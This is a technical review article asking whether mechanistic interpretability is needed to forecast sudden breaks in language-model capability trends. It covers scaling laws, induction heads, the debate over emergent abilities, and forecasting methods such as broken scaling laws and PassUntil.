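# Is mechanistic understanding needed to anticipate breaks in AI capability trends?

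## What counts as a break in a capability trend, and as anticipating one?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts over billions or trillions of examples to improve its predictions. As developers have built larger models and trained them on more text, the average quality of these predictions has improved along curves regular enough to extrapolate. Particular abilities have improved less regularly. For example, performance at arithmetic, or at copying a pattern from earlier in a document, can stay near zero for a long time and then rise over a short stretch of training, or between one model size and the next.

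Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes internally. Some researchers hope it can give earlier warning of jumps in capability than any test of the network's behaviour. It is hard to settle whether forecasters need it for that, partly because "break", "warning" and "need" can each mean several things.

### Loss and the standard scaling law

Loss is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text it was not trained on and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The first two losses average 1.50 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential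 of the average loss, so log-perplexity is the same quantity as average loss. In this example perplexity is about 4.5, roughly as if the model were choosing among four or five equally likely tokens each time.

A model that gave both tokens a probability of 0.22 would also have an average loss of 1.50, but it would be neither as sure nor as wrong as the first model. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that two models with equal loss can differ in this way and may differ in ability too.

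A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss, or a task score, as a function of model size, data or computing power. The standard one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would incur. The second term is the extra loss from finite size, because even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal. The third is the extra loss from finite training, because the network is trained on only D tokens and for a limited number of steps. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With those exponents, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by about 21 per cent, and doubling the data cuts the third by about 18 per cent. For Chinchilla, which Hoffmann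 and colleagues then built with 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

None of this requires knowing how the network works. Any predictor's loss can be split into an unavoidable part, a part due to size and a part due to training. The power-law shape of the last two terms drew on theoretical results for simpler cases, which suggested exponents near one half. The measured exponents were lower, and the researchers kept those. The fit used only model sizes, amounts of data and final losses. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) still uses this form and fits the same five constants.

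It is also useful. Chinchilla used the same computing budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but divided it between model size and data according to the scaling analysis, which gave it a quarter as many parameters. Its perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was 7.16, against Gopher's 7.75, a difference of 0.08 in log-perplexity. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that some of this difference may come from test text leaking into Chinchilla's larger training set. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0. But it did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including formal logic, and a formula for average loss does not predict results in individual subjects.

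### Breaks within a run, across sizes and across release dates

A break is a lasting change in the slope or form of a trend, so brief spikes in loss from which a training run recovers do not count. A power law with its floor subtracted is a straight line on logarithmic axes. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero et al., 2022) therefore treats a break as a transition between two nearly straight segments, with one constant for its location and another for its sharpness.

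The horizontal axis matters most. On one kind of curve it is training time, and each point is a checkpoint, a copy of the same network saved partway through training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known break of this kind in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They measured in-context learning, the help that a model gets from earlier text in the same passage, by comparing its loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the gap grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. For the large models, that window was perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the run. The change appeared as a small bump in the overall loss curve.

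A curve across model sizes is different because each point is a separate network that has finished training. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a hint of a bend in their data, where straight lines through the low, middle and high thirds of their computing budgets had different slopes. They left this complication for later work. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) allows for the bend by adding two power laws in computing power, so the slope can change as the budget grows. Those bends are gentle. Scores on single tasks can change much more sharply, both across model sizes and during training, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

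The third kind of curve plots released products, often from competing companies, over time. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a speed-up on three of four measures. The speed-up coincided with the 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On the group's main index, which combines many tests, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the rate for other models is 6 points a year.

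Evidence about breaks during training does not automatically carry over to breaks across model sizes, or vice versa. For example, after an abrupt change early in training, the in-context learning score is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters. A plot of this score against size would be flat for finished models with two or more layers, even though each of them went through the abrupt change. Conversely, a task score that jumps between two model sizes may have risen gradually while the larger model was training, but a plot of only finished models would not show this.

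Trends plotted by release date are even further removed from what happens inside a training run. Epoch AI notes that several changes came within a few months of each other: more computing power spent on each answer, heavier use of reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good results), and written-out reasoning. Together they look more like a switch to a new method than a bend in a single scaling law. A tool that detects a coming jump inside a training run does not help predict whether a company will change its methods next quarter.

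Within a training run, researchers can inspect the network that is going to change because it already exists. Across sizes, they can inspect only the smaller networks and must assume that the larger one will develop similarly. Across release dates, the network and its training method may not exist yet. Most mechanistic work has been done within runs, and even complete success there would leave the other two cases open.

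### Lead time and false alarms

Anticipating a break means predicting it before it happens, not just noticing it promptly. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) sets out a workable scheme for breaks within a training run, and describes forecasting across model sizes as "orthogonal" to it. The event is the first moment a behavioural score crosses a threshold fixed in advance. The forecaster sees only the training record so far and may raise one alarm. Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the event. An alarm after the event gets no credit, and raising no alarm on a run where the event occurs counts as a miss.

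The threshold has to be an absolute number. Howe at first used half of each run's maximum, but an extreme value late in one run spoiled that definition. A forecaster could not have used it anyway, since nobody knows a run's maximum until the run is over.

Lead time alone is not enough to judge an alarm, because one that sounds at the first step of every run would score well. The scheme therefore also measures false alarms, meaning the share of runs in which the alarm sounds but the capability never appears. Runs in which the capability never appears are rare in ordinary practice, so Howe creates them and the scheme treats them as "blocked runs". One method is to remove all repetition from the training text, which leaves a network with no reason to learn to copy repeated patterns.

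A good ranking score can also mislead, though less obviously. Howe trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random starting point, and tried to forecast when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence. A rule based on training loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight, put the 30 runs in almost exactly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.977). But its median lead time was 50 steps, for events that came 5,650 to 7,400 steps into training. Howe calls this "a nowcast, not a forecast", since the rule detected the jump as it began.

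This scheme works poorly for breaks across release dates. One can measure lead time in months, but there is no blocked run on which to count false alarms, because nobody can rerun a year like 2024 without reasoning models.

### Activations, probes, ablation and circuits

Behavioural measures, such as loss, test scores and capability indices, are computed from a model's outputs. Internal measures are computed from its weights, which stay fixed after training, or from its activations, the intermediate numbers it produces for each input.

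Nearly all the networks in question are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to these numbers. Part of each layer processes each position separately, and the rest consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. For each token, a head weights every earlier position by how well its contents match a query computed from the current token, then copies a transformed version of those contents in proportion to the weights.

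Researchers have two basic ways of testing ideas about a network's internals. The first is to train a probe, a simple classifier, on the network's activations. If a probe can classify sentences by tense, for example, then the activations contain that information, although the network may not use it. The second is ablation, which tests for use. The researcher removes a part of the network, or overwrites its activations with neutral values, and sees what fails. If a behaviour collapses, the part was necessary for it. To test whether the part is sufficient, the researcher keeps it and overwrites everything else.

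A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues observe that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. Mechanistic understanding here means an account of such a computation that has held up under causal tests, such as tests of necessity and sufficiency.

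### The induction head

The standard example is the circuit that completes repeated patterns. If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again later, a sensible guess for the next token is B. Two attention heads in different layers can together produce that guess.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the position after it. The position that holds B now also carries a record that A came just before.
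2. In a later layer, at the second A, an induction head looks for positions whose record matches the current token. It finds the position that holds B.
3. The induction head copies B from there, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore test for induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised facts about language don't help. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and also makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

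The circuit also causes recognisable mistakes. After the jump in in-context learning, models were better at completing repeats of "The Dursleys" in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. They were worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appeared, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The induction head uses the previous-token head's output, so it must be in a later layer. A standard one-layer transformer therefore cannot contain the circuit, and the one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained never acquired much in-context learning. The mechanism explains why in-context learning jumps between one layer and two and then stays level in larger models, whereas a fitted curve would only record that pattern.

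The causal evidence is strongest in small models. When Olsson and colleagues ablated induction heads in small attention-only networks, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They did not run ablations on their largest models, where the evidence is mainly correlational, including that the heads form in the same period of training as the jump in in-context learning.

### Three readings of "needed"

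In its strongest form, the claim that mechanistic understanding is needed means that no break can be forecast without it. A dependable forecast from behaviour alone would refute that, at least for the kind of break it predicted.

A weaker claim is that mechanistic evidence gives earlier or more reliable warning than behavioural evidence alone. Testing this requires comparing the two on the same runs and the same event, with lead times measured at an equal rate of false alarms. The behavioural rule must be the best anyone can devise, because beating a poor one proves little.

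Mechanistic understanding may only explain breaks after they happen, and much of the existing evidence is compatible with this view. Barez and colleagues describe nearly all demonstrations of internal early warning as retrospective. In these demonstrations, researchers take apart the finished mechanism, derive a measure from it, and apply that measure to checkpoints saved earlier in training. A forecaster who had never seen the finished mechanism would not have known what to measure at the time.

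The following sections test all three. The first and the last could both be true if some breaks can't be anticipated by any method. The answer may also differ between training runs, model sizes and release dates.

Successful warning from an internal measure also would not, by itself, show that mechanistic understanding is needed. Anyone can compute the overall magnitude of a network's weights, for example, without knowing what the network is doing. If a measure like that gave good warning of breaks, it would be a reason to look inside networks, but the warning would not depend on understanding them.

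## Why can a curve that fits past data miss a coming break?

A fitted curve can miss a break because the data collected so far contain no measurable sign of it. It can also miss one because loss is averaged over so many tokens that a sudden gain on a few of them barely changes it. Even a correct forecast of loss may be of little use for predicting the score on a particular task, because the relation between loss and task scores is often irregular. These three problems have different remedies, and the first can't be solved with the same data alone.

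### A sharp break leaves almost no trace beforehand

The formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* makes the first problem exact. For a curve with n breaks it is

y = a + b x^(-c0) × (1 + (x/d_1)^(1/f_1))^(-c_1 f_1) × ... × (1 + (x/d_n)^(1/f_n))^(-c_n f_n)

Here y is the measure to forecast, such as loss or an error rate, and x is whatever grows, such as the number of training examples or parameters. The constant a is the floor that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve above that floor, and c0 is the slope of the first segment on logarithmic axes. Each break adds three constants. For break i, d_i is the location, c_i is the change in slope, and f_i is how gradual that change is, with small values giving a sharp corner. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law with a floor.

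Take a single break with c = 0.2. Well below the break, x/d is small, so the extra factor is close to 1 and the old trend continues. Well above it, the factor is close to (x/d)^(-0.2), which makes the curve steeper by 0.2. The value of f decides how early the change starts to show:

| Position of x | Extra factor, sharp break (f = 0.1) | Extra factor, gradual break (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the break point | 0.999999999998 | 0.981 |
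| Half the break point | 0.99998 | 0.922 |
| At the break point | 0.986 | 0.871 |
| Twice the break point | 0.871 | 0.803 |
| Ten times the break point | 0.631 | 0.619 |

Both curves end up between 37 and 38 per cent below the old trend once the floor is subtracted. But at a tenth of the break point, the gradual break has lowered the curve by about 2 per cent, while the sharp one has lowered it by about 2 parts in a trillion. A standard 32-bit number, with about seven significant digits, could not record a difference that small, and results vary by far more between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. The 2 per cent drop is also easy to miss, because a slightly different slope or floor would account for much of it.

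Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable when its possible values all fit the data equally well. A sharp break far beyond the data is unidentifiable because adding one to any fitted curve, at any distant location and with almost any change of slope, does not change how well the curve fits the existing points.

Ordinary error bars don't cover this possibility. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that the uncertainty band around a loss forecast widens as the forecast moves away from the pilot runs, because a small error in the exponent has a larger effect at greater distances. The band is conditional on the power law continuing to hold, so it doesn't measure the chance that the law will change. The same work recommends checking for trends in the residuals, the gaps between the points and the fitted curve, before committing a larger budget. With precise enough measurements, that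 check could catch the gradual break in the table, but it could not catch the sharp one using data that extend only a tenth of the way to the break.

### Four-digit addition and sparse parity

In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and his co-authors trained small one-layer transformers to add four-digit numbers. They varied the training set from 144 to 1,008 examples and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each size to reduce noise. The scaling curve steepened sharply near 415 examples. They could extrapolate it accurately only when the fit included some runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the break point.

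They then repeated the exercise with noiseless points generated from the fitted formula, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs. The fit still needed points up to 415. Noise therefore explains why the real forecast came only at 720, after the break, but even without noise the forecast would have come at roughly the break itself, giving no advance warning.

This was not a weak formula. It extrapolated better than four simpler ones on 69 per cent of image tasks and 75 per cent of language tasks, and in one case it was accurate at scales more than 100,000 times larger than those used in the fit. Distance alone was not the obstacle. But Caballero and his co-authors knew of no way to extrapolate past an additional sharp break that lies well beyond the data. They also found that points from before a sharp break are often useless for predicting what follows it, so a long record of smooth progress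 may count for little once the trend has changed. (There are exceptions. When only one observation lies beyond the break, the earlier points are indispensable.)

Fitting several inputs together makes breaks somewhat easier to predict. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate can all vary at once. The paper studies the limits of prediction using sparse parity, a task in which a network sees 40 binary digits and must learn whether the number of ones at four particular positions is even or odd, without being told which four. Neither loss nor error visibly improves for the first few hundred training steps, but the formula still extrapolated the later drop accurately.

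In the noiseless simulation, the fit again needed some points close enough to each break. With two inputs, such as model size and training steps, a break is a line across the plane of inputs rather than a single point, so "close" means near that line. Results from models that have already crossed the line can help locate it for models that have not, but the fit cannot locate a line that no model has come near.

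The floor can be as hard to identify as a break. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fitted the standard scaling law to separate samples of 128 runs, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied wildly. A forecast far enough beyond the data depends almost entirely on that estimate.

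They also compared two transformer designs, one that normalises activations before each part of a layer and one that does so afterwards. The second appeared to overtake the first at sizes beyond those tested if each design had its own floor, but the first stayed ahead if both shared one. The same measurements therefore supported opposite long-range forecasts, and could not show which assumption about the floors was right.

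Poor tuning can also obscure the trend. Lourie and colleagues saw no clear scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so careless tuning raises the loss most at the small end of the curve and could produce a bend unrelated to any new capability.

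### A smooth total can hide an abrupt skill

Suppose that a skill matters for one token in every thousand, and that a model acquires it suddenly. On those tokens the loss falls from 5 to 1, which means that the typical probability given to the right token rises from under 1 per cent to about 37 per cent. Anyone testing that skill would see a model that could not do the task turn into one that often can. The effect on total loss is

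0.001 × (5 − 1) = 0.004

For comparison, the standard formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94, so the drop is about 0.2 per cent of the total. By the same formula, training Chinchilla on 9 per cent more text would reduce its loss by the same amount. Someone watching only the total loss could not tell whether the model had gained a new skill or become very slightly better at everything.

The quantisation model, a simplified theory of learning, explains how many such jumps can add up to a smooth total. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a version in which a network learns discrete skills one at a time, and its loss is roughly the combined frequency of the skills it still lacks. If a few skills are very common, a long tail of others is rare, and the network learns the common ones first, the loss falls smoothly even though the network learns each skill abruptly.

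Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common skill is proportional to i^(-1.3). Once the network has learned the first n skills, the combined frequency of the rest is roughly proportional to n^(-0.3), a power law. After the first thousand, learning one more skill reduces this combined frequency by only about 0.03 per cent. The smooth curve reflects how the frequencies are distributed, and it would look the same if any two equally common skills swapped places. So under this model, even a perfect measurement of the combined frequency wouldn't show which skill comes next.

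Real networks may not learn in such tidy units, but some direct evidence supports the pattern. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracks the loss on individual tokens in a synthetic task where each example has one correct answer token. The loss on a given token stayed roughly level, fell over a short period along an S-shaped curve, and then levelled off. The smooth total loss was the sum of many such falls at different times. Learning on ordinary text may be messier than on this simple task.

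Averaging loss across tokens hides sudden gains in rare skills much more than in common ones. When in-context learning suddenly improved, total loss showed a small bump because using earlier text helps predict a large share of tokens.

Tracking the tokens or tasks of interest separately avoids the problem of averaging and requires no knowledge of the network's internals, so averaging is a poor argument for mechanistic understanding. But separate tracking does not guarantee a warning, because an S-shaped curve is nearly flat before its fall. Suppose the loss on a token follows a logistic curve from 5 down to 1, and call the curve's time constant its width. Five widths before the midpoint, the loss has fallen by about 0.03. Ten widths before, it has fallen by about 0.0002. Tracking the token separately reveals the jump when it comes, and perhaps slightly earlier, but the curve still shows almost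 no sign of it well beforehand.

### From loss to task scores

Forecasters often work in two steps, first predicting loss from computing power and then predicting a task score from loss. The second step is much less dependable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had reported predictable scaling. They counted a task as predictable if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, met that standard. They sorted the other 28 into five classes:

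- **Inverse:** the score gets worse as loss improves.
- **Nonmonotonic:** the score changes direction along the way.
- **Noisy:** the score improves, but with a lot of scatter.
- **Trendless:** the score has no visible relation to loss.
- **Breakthrough:** the score stays low and then climbs along an S-shaped curve.

Only some of the tasks in the 61 per cent have breaks. Breakthrough tasks do, and nonmonotonic ones arguably do, but forecasts fail on noisy or trendless tasks for a different reason. Some apparent breakthroughs come from the choice of scoring metric, although others persist when researchers change it.

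The trends also depended on seemingly minor choices. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, models trained on two web collections fell on the same curve when the researchers measured loss on web text. When they measured loss on code instead, one collection looked much better than the other. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the same switch reversed which collection looked better.

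Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks used in two projects and found that three showed different trends in each. CommonsenseQA changed direction in one project but scaled cleanly in the other, which had used more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one project only because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Irregularities like these come from the experiments, so better practice could remove them, and the 2025 paper leaves open the possibility that improved methods will make task forecasts more reliable.

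Even knowing a model's future loss exactly does not ensure an accurate forecast of its task performance. Hu and colleagues tested a conventional S-shaped formula using the true average loss at every later checkpoint, and its predictions of the model's accuracy were still off by an average of 3.56 percentage points across 66 tasks. The error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones.

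### When equal loss means equal ability

There is an important regularity on the other side. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to test questions, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. The two were related by a power law with a floor on each side:

task loss = K × (text loss − floor for text)^k + floor for task

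Changing the training text moved this curve substantially. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could read at once or the optimisation settings hardly moved it at all, and even changing the architecture had little effect. For example, they trained a transformer, Llama, and a model called Mamba, which replaces attention with a running internal state. Each had about 420 million parameters and had read about 8 billion tokens:

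| Training text | Llama, loss on general text | Llama, loss on task answers | Mamba, loss on general text | Mamba, loss on task answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | 3.41 | 4.68 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

Within each row, the two architectures have similar losses, though less so for FineWeb-Edu, where Mamba did slightly worse on general text and better on the tasks. Across rows, models with the same loss on general text can have different losses on the tasks. The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 both averaged 3.58 on general text, but their losses on the task answers differed by 0.74. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) similarly reports that two series of models with the same architecture but different training text could have equal loss on held-out text and still perform differently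 on tasks.

In their 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues call this regularity the perplexity–capability correspondence. With the training text held fixed, models of equal perplexity tend to have equal capabilities, even when nobody could have predicted those capabilities. This is compatible with the finding that only 39 per cent of tasks scale predictably, because models trained on the same text can share one relation between loss and task score even if that relation contains a jump.

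The correspondence between loss and capability is therefore useful for forecasting when a capability already seen in one model will appear in another. If an ability appeared when an earlier model's loss reached 2.0, a larger model or a new architecture trained on the same text should acquire it at about the same loss, and a scaling law can estimate how much computing power that will take. The correspondence is also enough for a researcher who only wants the better of two architectures, since the one that reaches every loss with less computing power should also reach every capability with less.

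Comparing models by loss cannot show what the first model to reach a new lowest loss will be able to do, because there is no earlier model at that loss to compare it with. The comparison also stops being valid if a developer changes the training text. The evidence covers conventional training on next-token prediction, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that at least one unusual method, which gradually adds layers to the model during training, changes how perplexity translates into accuracy.

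Task loss is also an imperfect stand-in for ability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, Mamba's loss followed the power law well, but its accuracy never rose above chance. A smooth forecast of task loss may therefore be correct without predicting when accuracy will rise above chance.

### What Bayesian and learned extrapolators add

Newer methods try to predict a range of plausible futures instead of relying on a single best-fitting curve. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, many with breaks, and trained a transformer to predict the later part of each curve from the earlier part. Given a real curve, the transformer returns a probability distribution over future values. Its prior, meaning its assumptions about what scaling curves usually look like, comes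 from the artificial curves.

This improved accuracy and estimates of uncertainty. On 72 curves from image tasks, the average error on a logarithmic scale was 0.028, compared with 0.041 for the broken scaling law. The prior was especially helpful for double descent, a pattern in which error falls, rises and then falls again. If the data ended during the rise, the broken scaling law predicted that error would keep rising forever. The network predicted that error would eventually fall, though the timing was uncertain, because the artificial curves it was trained on always turned down again.

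The network could do this only for a break whose form its training had covered. When a curve was falling at the end of the observed data, Lee and colleagues deliberately trained the network to predict that the fall would continue without a new break. They considered unexpected breaks too hard to predict from such data, since almost anything could happen, and expected that allowing for them would make the uncertainty too wide to be useful. In one of their double-descent examples, the data stopped during the first fall, and the forecast missed the rise that followed. The uncertainty range therefore accounts for many things but largely excludes unexpected breaks, which are what a forecaster of breaks cares about.

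Hu and colleagues instead trained a predictor on 9,504 accuracy histories, covering 66 tasks in each of 144 real training runs. For a new run, it uses the accuracy scores from the first fifth of training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens to forecast the remaining scores. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the conventional formula. The range between its 10th and 90th percentile forecasts contained 77.6 per cent of later scores, close to the intended 80. It also worked on 13 tasks that were not in its training data.

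Comparison with simpler versions of the predictor shows that about 90 per cent of the gain came from replacing the fixed formula with a flexible predictor that uses the accuracy history. The other 10 per cent, or roughly 0.16 percentage points, came from the individual token probabilities. Adding average loss to the accuracy history did not improve the predictions. So averaging discards useful information, as the arithmetic of rare skills suggests, but only a modest amount in these tests.

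These figures don't measure how well a method anticipates breaks. Hu and colleagues averaged prediction errors over many tasks and checkpoints, most of which may have been uneventful, so a method could do well on average while missing every sudden jump. Even the well-calibrated range left out more than a fifth of the scores, and those could cluster around breaks. The tests also covered only multiple-choice and similar tasks on openly available models. A learned predictor may recognise the early part of a pattern learned from other runs, even one too irregular for any simple formula. But it has no basis for predicting a new kind of break that has left no trace in the scores or token probabilities.

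## How well can breaks be forecast without looking inside the model?

Some breaks that ordinary test scores don't predict show up early in finer measurements of the same outputs. A model that appears to fail a task completely may succeed once in 50,000 attempts. If a slightly larger model succeeds once in 5,000, forecasters have a trend to extrapolate. Such early signs are the best reason to think that forecasters can do without mechanistic understanding. They are also relevant to a long-running dispute about whether abrupt jumps are real or result from how researchers score their tests.

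### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The paper lists dozens of examples and concludes that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

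Another example was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. But PaLM, a later model with the same basic design as GPT-3, did better than chance at 540 billion parameters. Both the flat curve and the developers' plausible guess about the architecture would have led a forecaster to expect too little from scale alone.

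Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten tokens are right |
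|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If an answer counts as correct only when all ten of its tokens are right, a rise in per-token accuracy from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts the score from 11 to 60 per cent, although the model has not changed abruptly. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. At a per-token accuracy of 0.5, the model answers one question in a thousand correctly, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

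The GPT-3 arithmetic results fit this account. When Schaeffer and his co-authors counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. They also produced artificial jumps in image classifiers by giving credit only when a classifier labelled several images in a row correctly. They did not claim that real jumps are impossible.

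The rise from 11 to 60 per cent matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right, even if accuracy per token improved smoothly. But if the scoring rule is the only reason for the jump, a forecaster can extrapolate the accuracy per token and convert it into accuracy on whole answers, without knowing anything about the network's internals.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on correct answers fell as models grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But this did not let them predict the size at which scores would start to rise.

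Later work found breaks that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) covers models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, all with the same architecture and training text, on 12 tasks. On eight tasks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of math word problems tested in both English and Chinese. On these, all three models performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. On the two exams, Du and colleagues found the same break when they measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer, which is a continuous metric.

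They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It improved before the bend, but this was misleading because a model can halve its score just by making its guesses less confident. On a question with four options, a model that confidently picks one at random averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25 per cent gets 0.75. Before the bend, the models did no better than 0.75, which requires no knowledge. The same caution applies to Schaeffer and his co-authors' finding that jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results vanished under the Brier score.

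Random variation between training runs can also look like a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that differed only in their random seed. On an addition task, the networks' results fell into separate clusters, even when measured by a continuous metric, the highest loss on any single token. If some networks of a given size learn a skill and others don't, a forecaster may only be able to estimate the odds that the next one will. In a different kind of test, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

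*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the original examples, but it doesn't explain the bend that Du and colleagues found. Forecasters therefore need methods that also work when changing the metric doesn't smooth the curve.

### Counting very rare successes

The most direct approach is to let a model try each question many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), a different team from Hu and Pan's, which trained a predictor on accuracy histories, call their version PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. The model samples answers at random, and a checker tests each one, until one or two pass. If r answers pass in K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, the method can detect pass rates of around one in 100,000.

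To extrapolate these rates, they start from the scaling law for loss. Suppose that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls towards zero as a power of model size N, with the same exponent α for every token. The probability of the whole answer is the exponential of minus the total loss, so

pass rate = exp(−c N^(−α))

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line, because log(−log(pass rate)) = log c − α log N. If α = 0.3 and a small model passes once in 100,000 attempts, each tenfold increase in size halves the negative logarithm of the pass rate, so the pass rate rises from 0.001 per cent to 0.3, then 5.6, then 23 per cent. An ordinary test would probably show two failures followed by a sudden success.

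Hu, Liu and colleagues trained models of 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast the pass rates of a model with 2.4 billion. They fitted a separate curve to each question, with help from the loss on the correct answer where passes were too rare:

| Test | Training text | Forecast pass rate | Actual pass rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing code) | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
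| HumanEval | Code and general text | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | Code and general text | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films from emojis) | Code and general text | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05 per cent error that the paper emphasises was the lowest of the four. Even so, Emoji Movie was a standard example of an emergent ability, and a forecast within 19 per cent is far more useful than a row of zeros. But the forecast covered only a short range. The larger model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one used in the fit and, because the amount of training text grew in proportion, took about 2.6 times as much computing power to train.

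The method does not work on multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives a score of about 25 per cent and hides tiny improvements. It also had problems with eight tasks that require a model to learn an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. On five, the pass rate rose smoothly but faster than the formula predicts, which the researchers call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts, so there were too few data points to judge.

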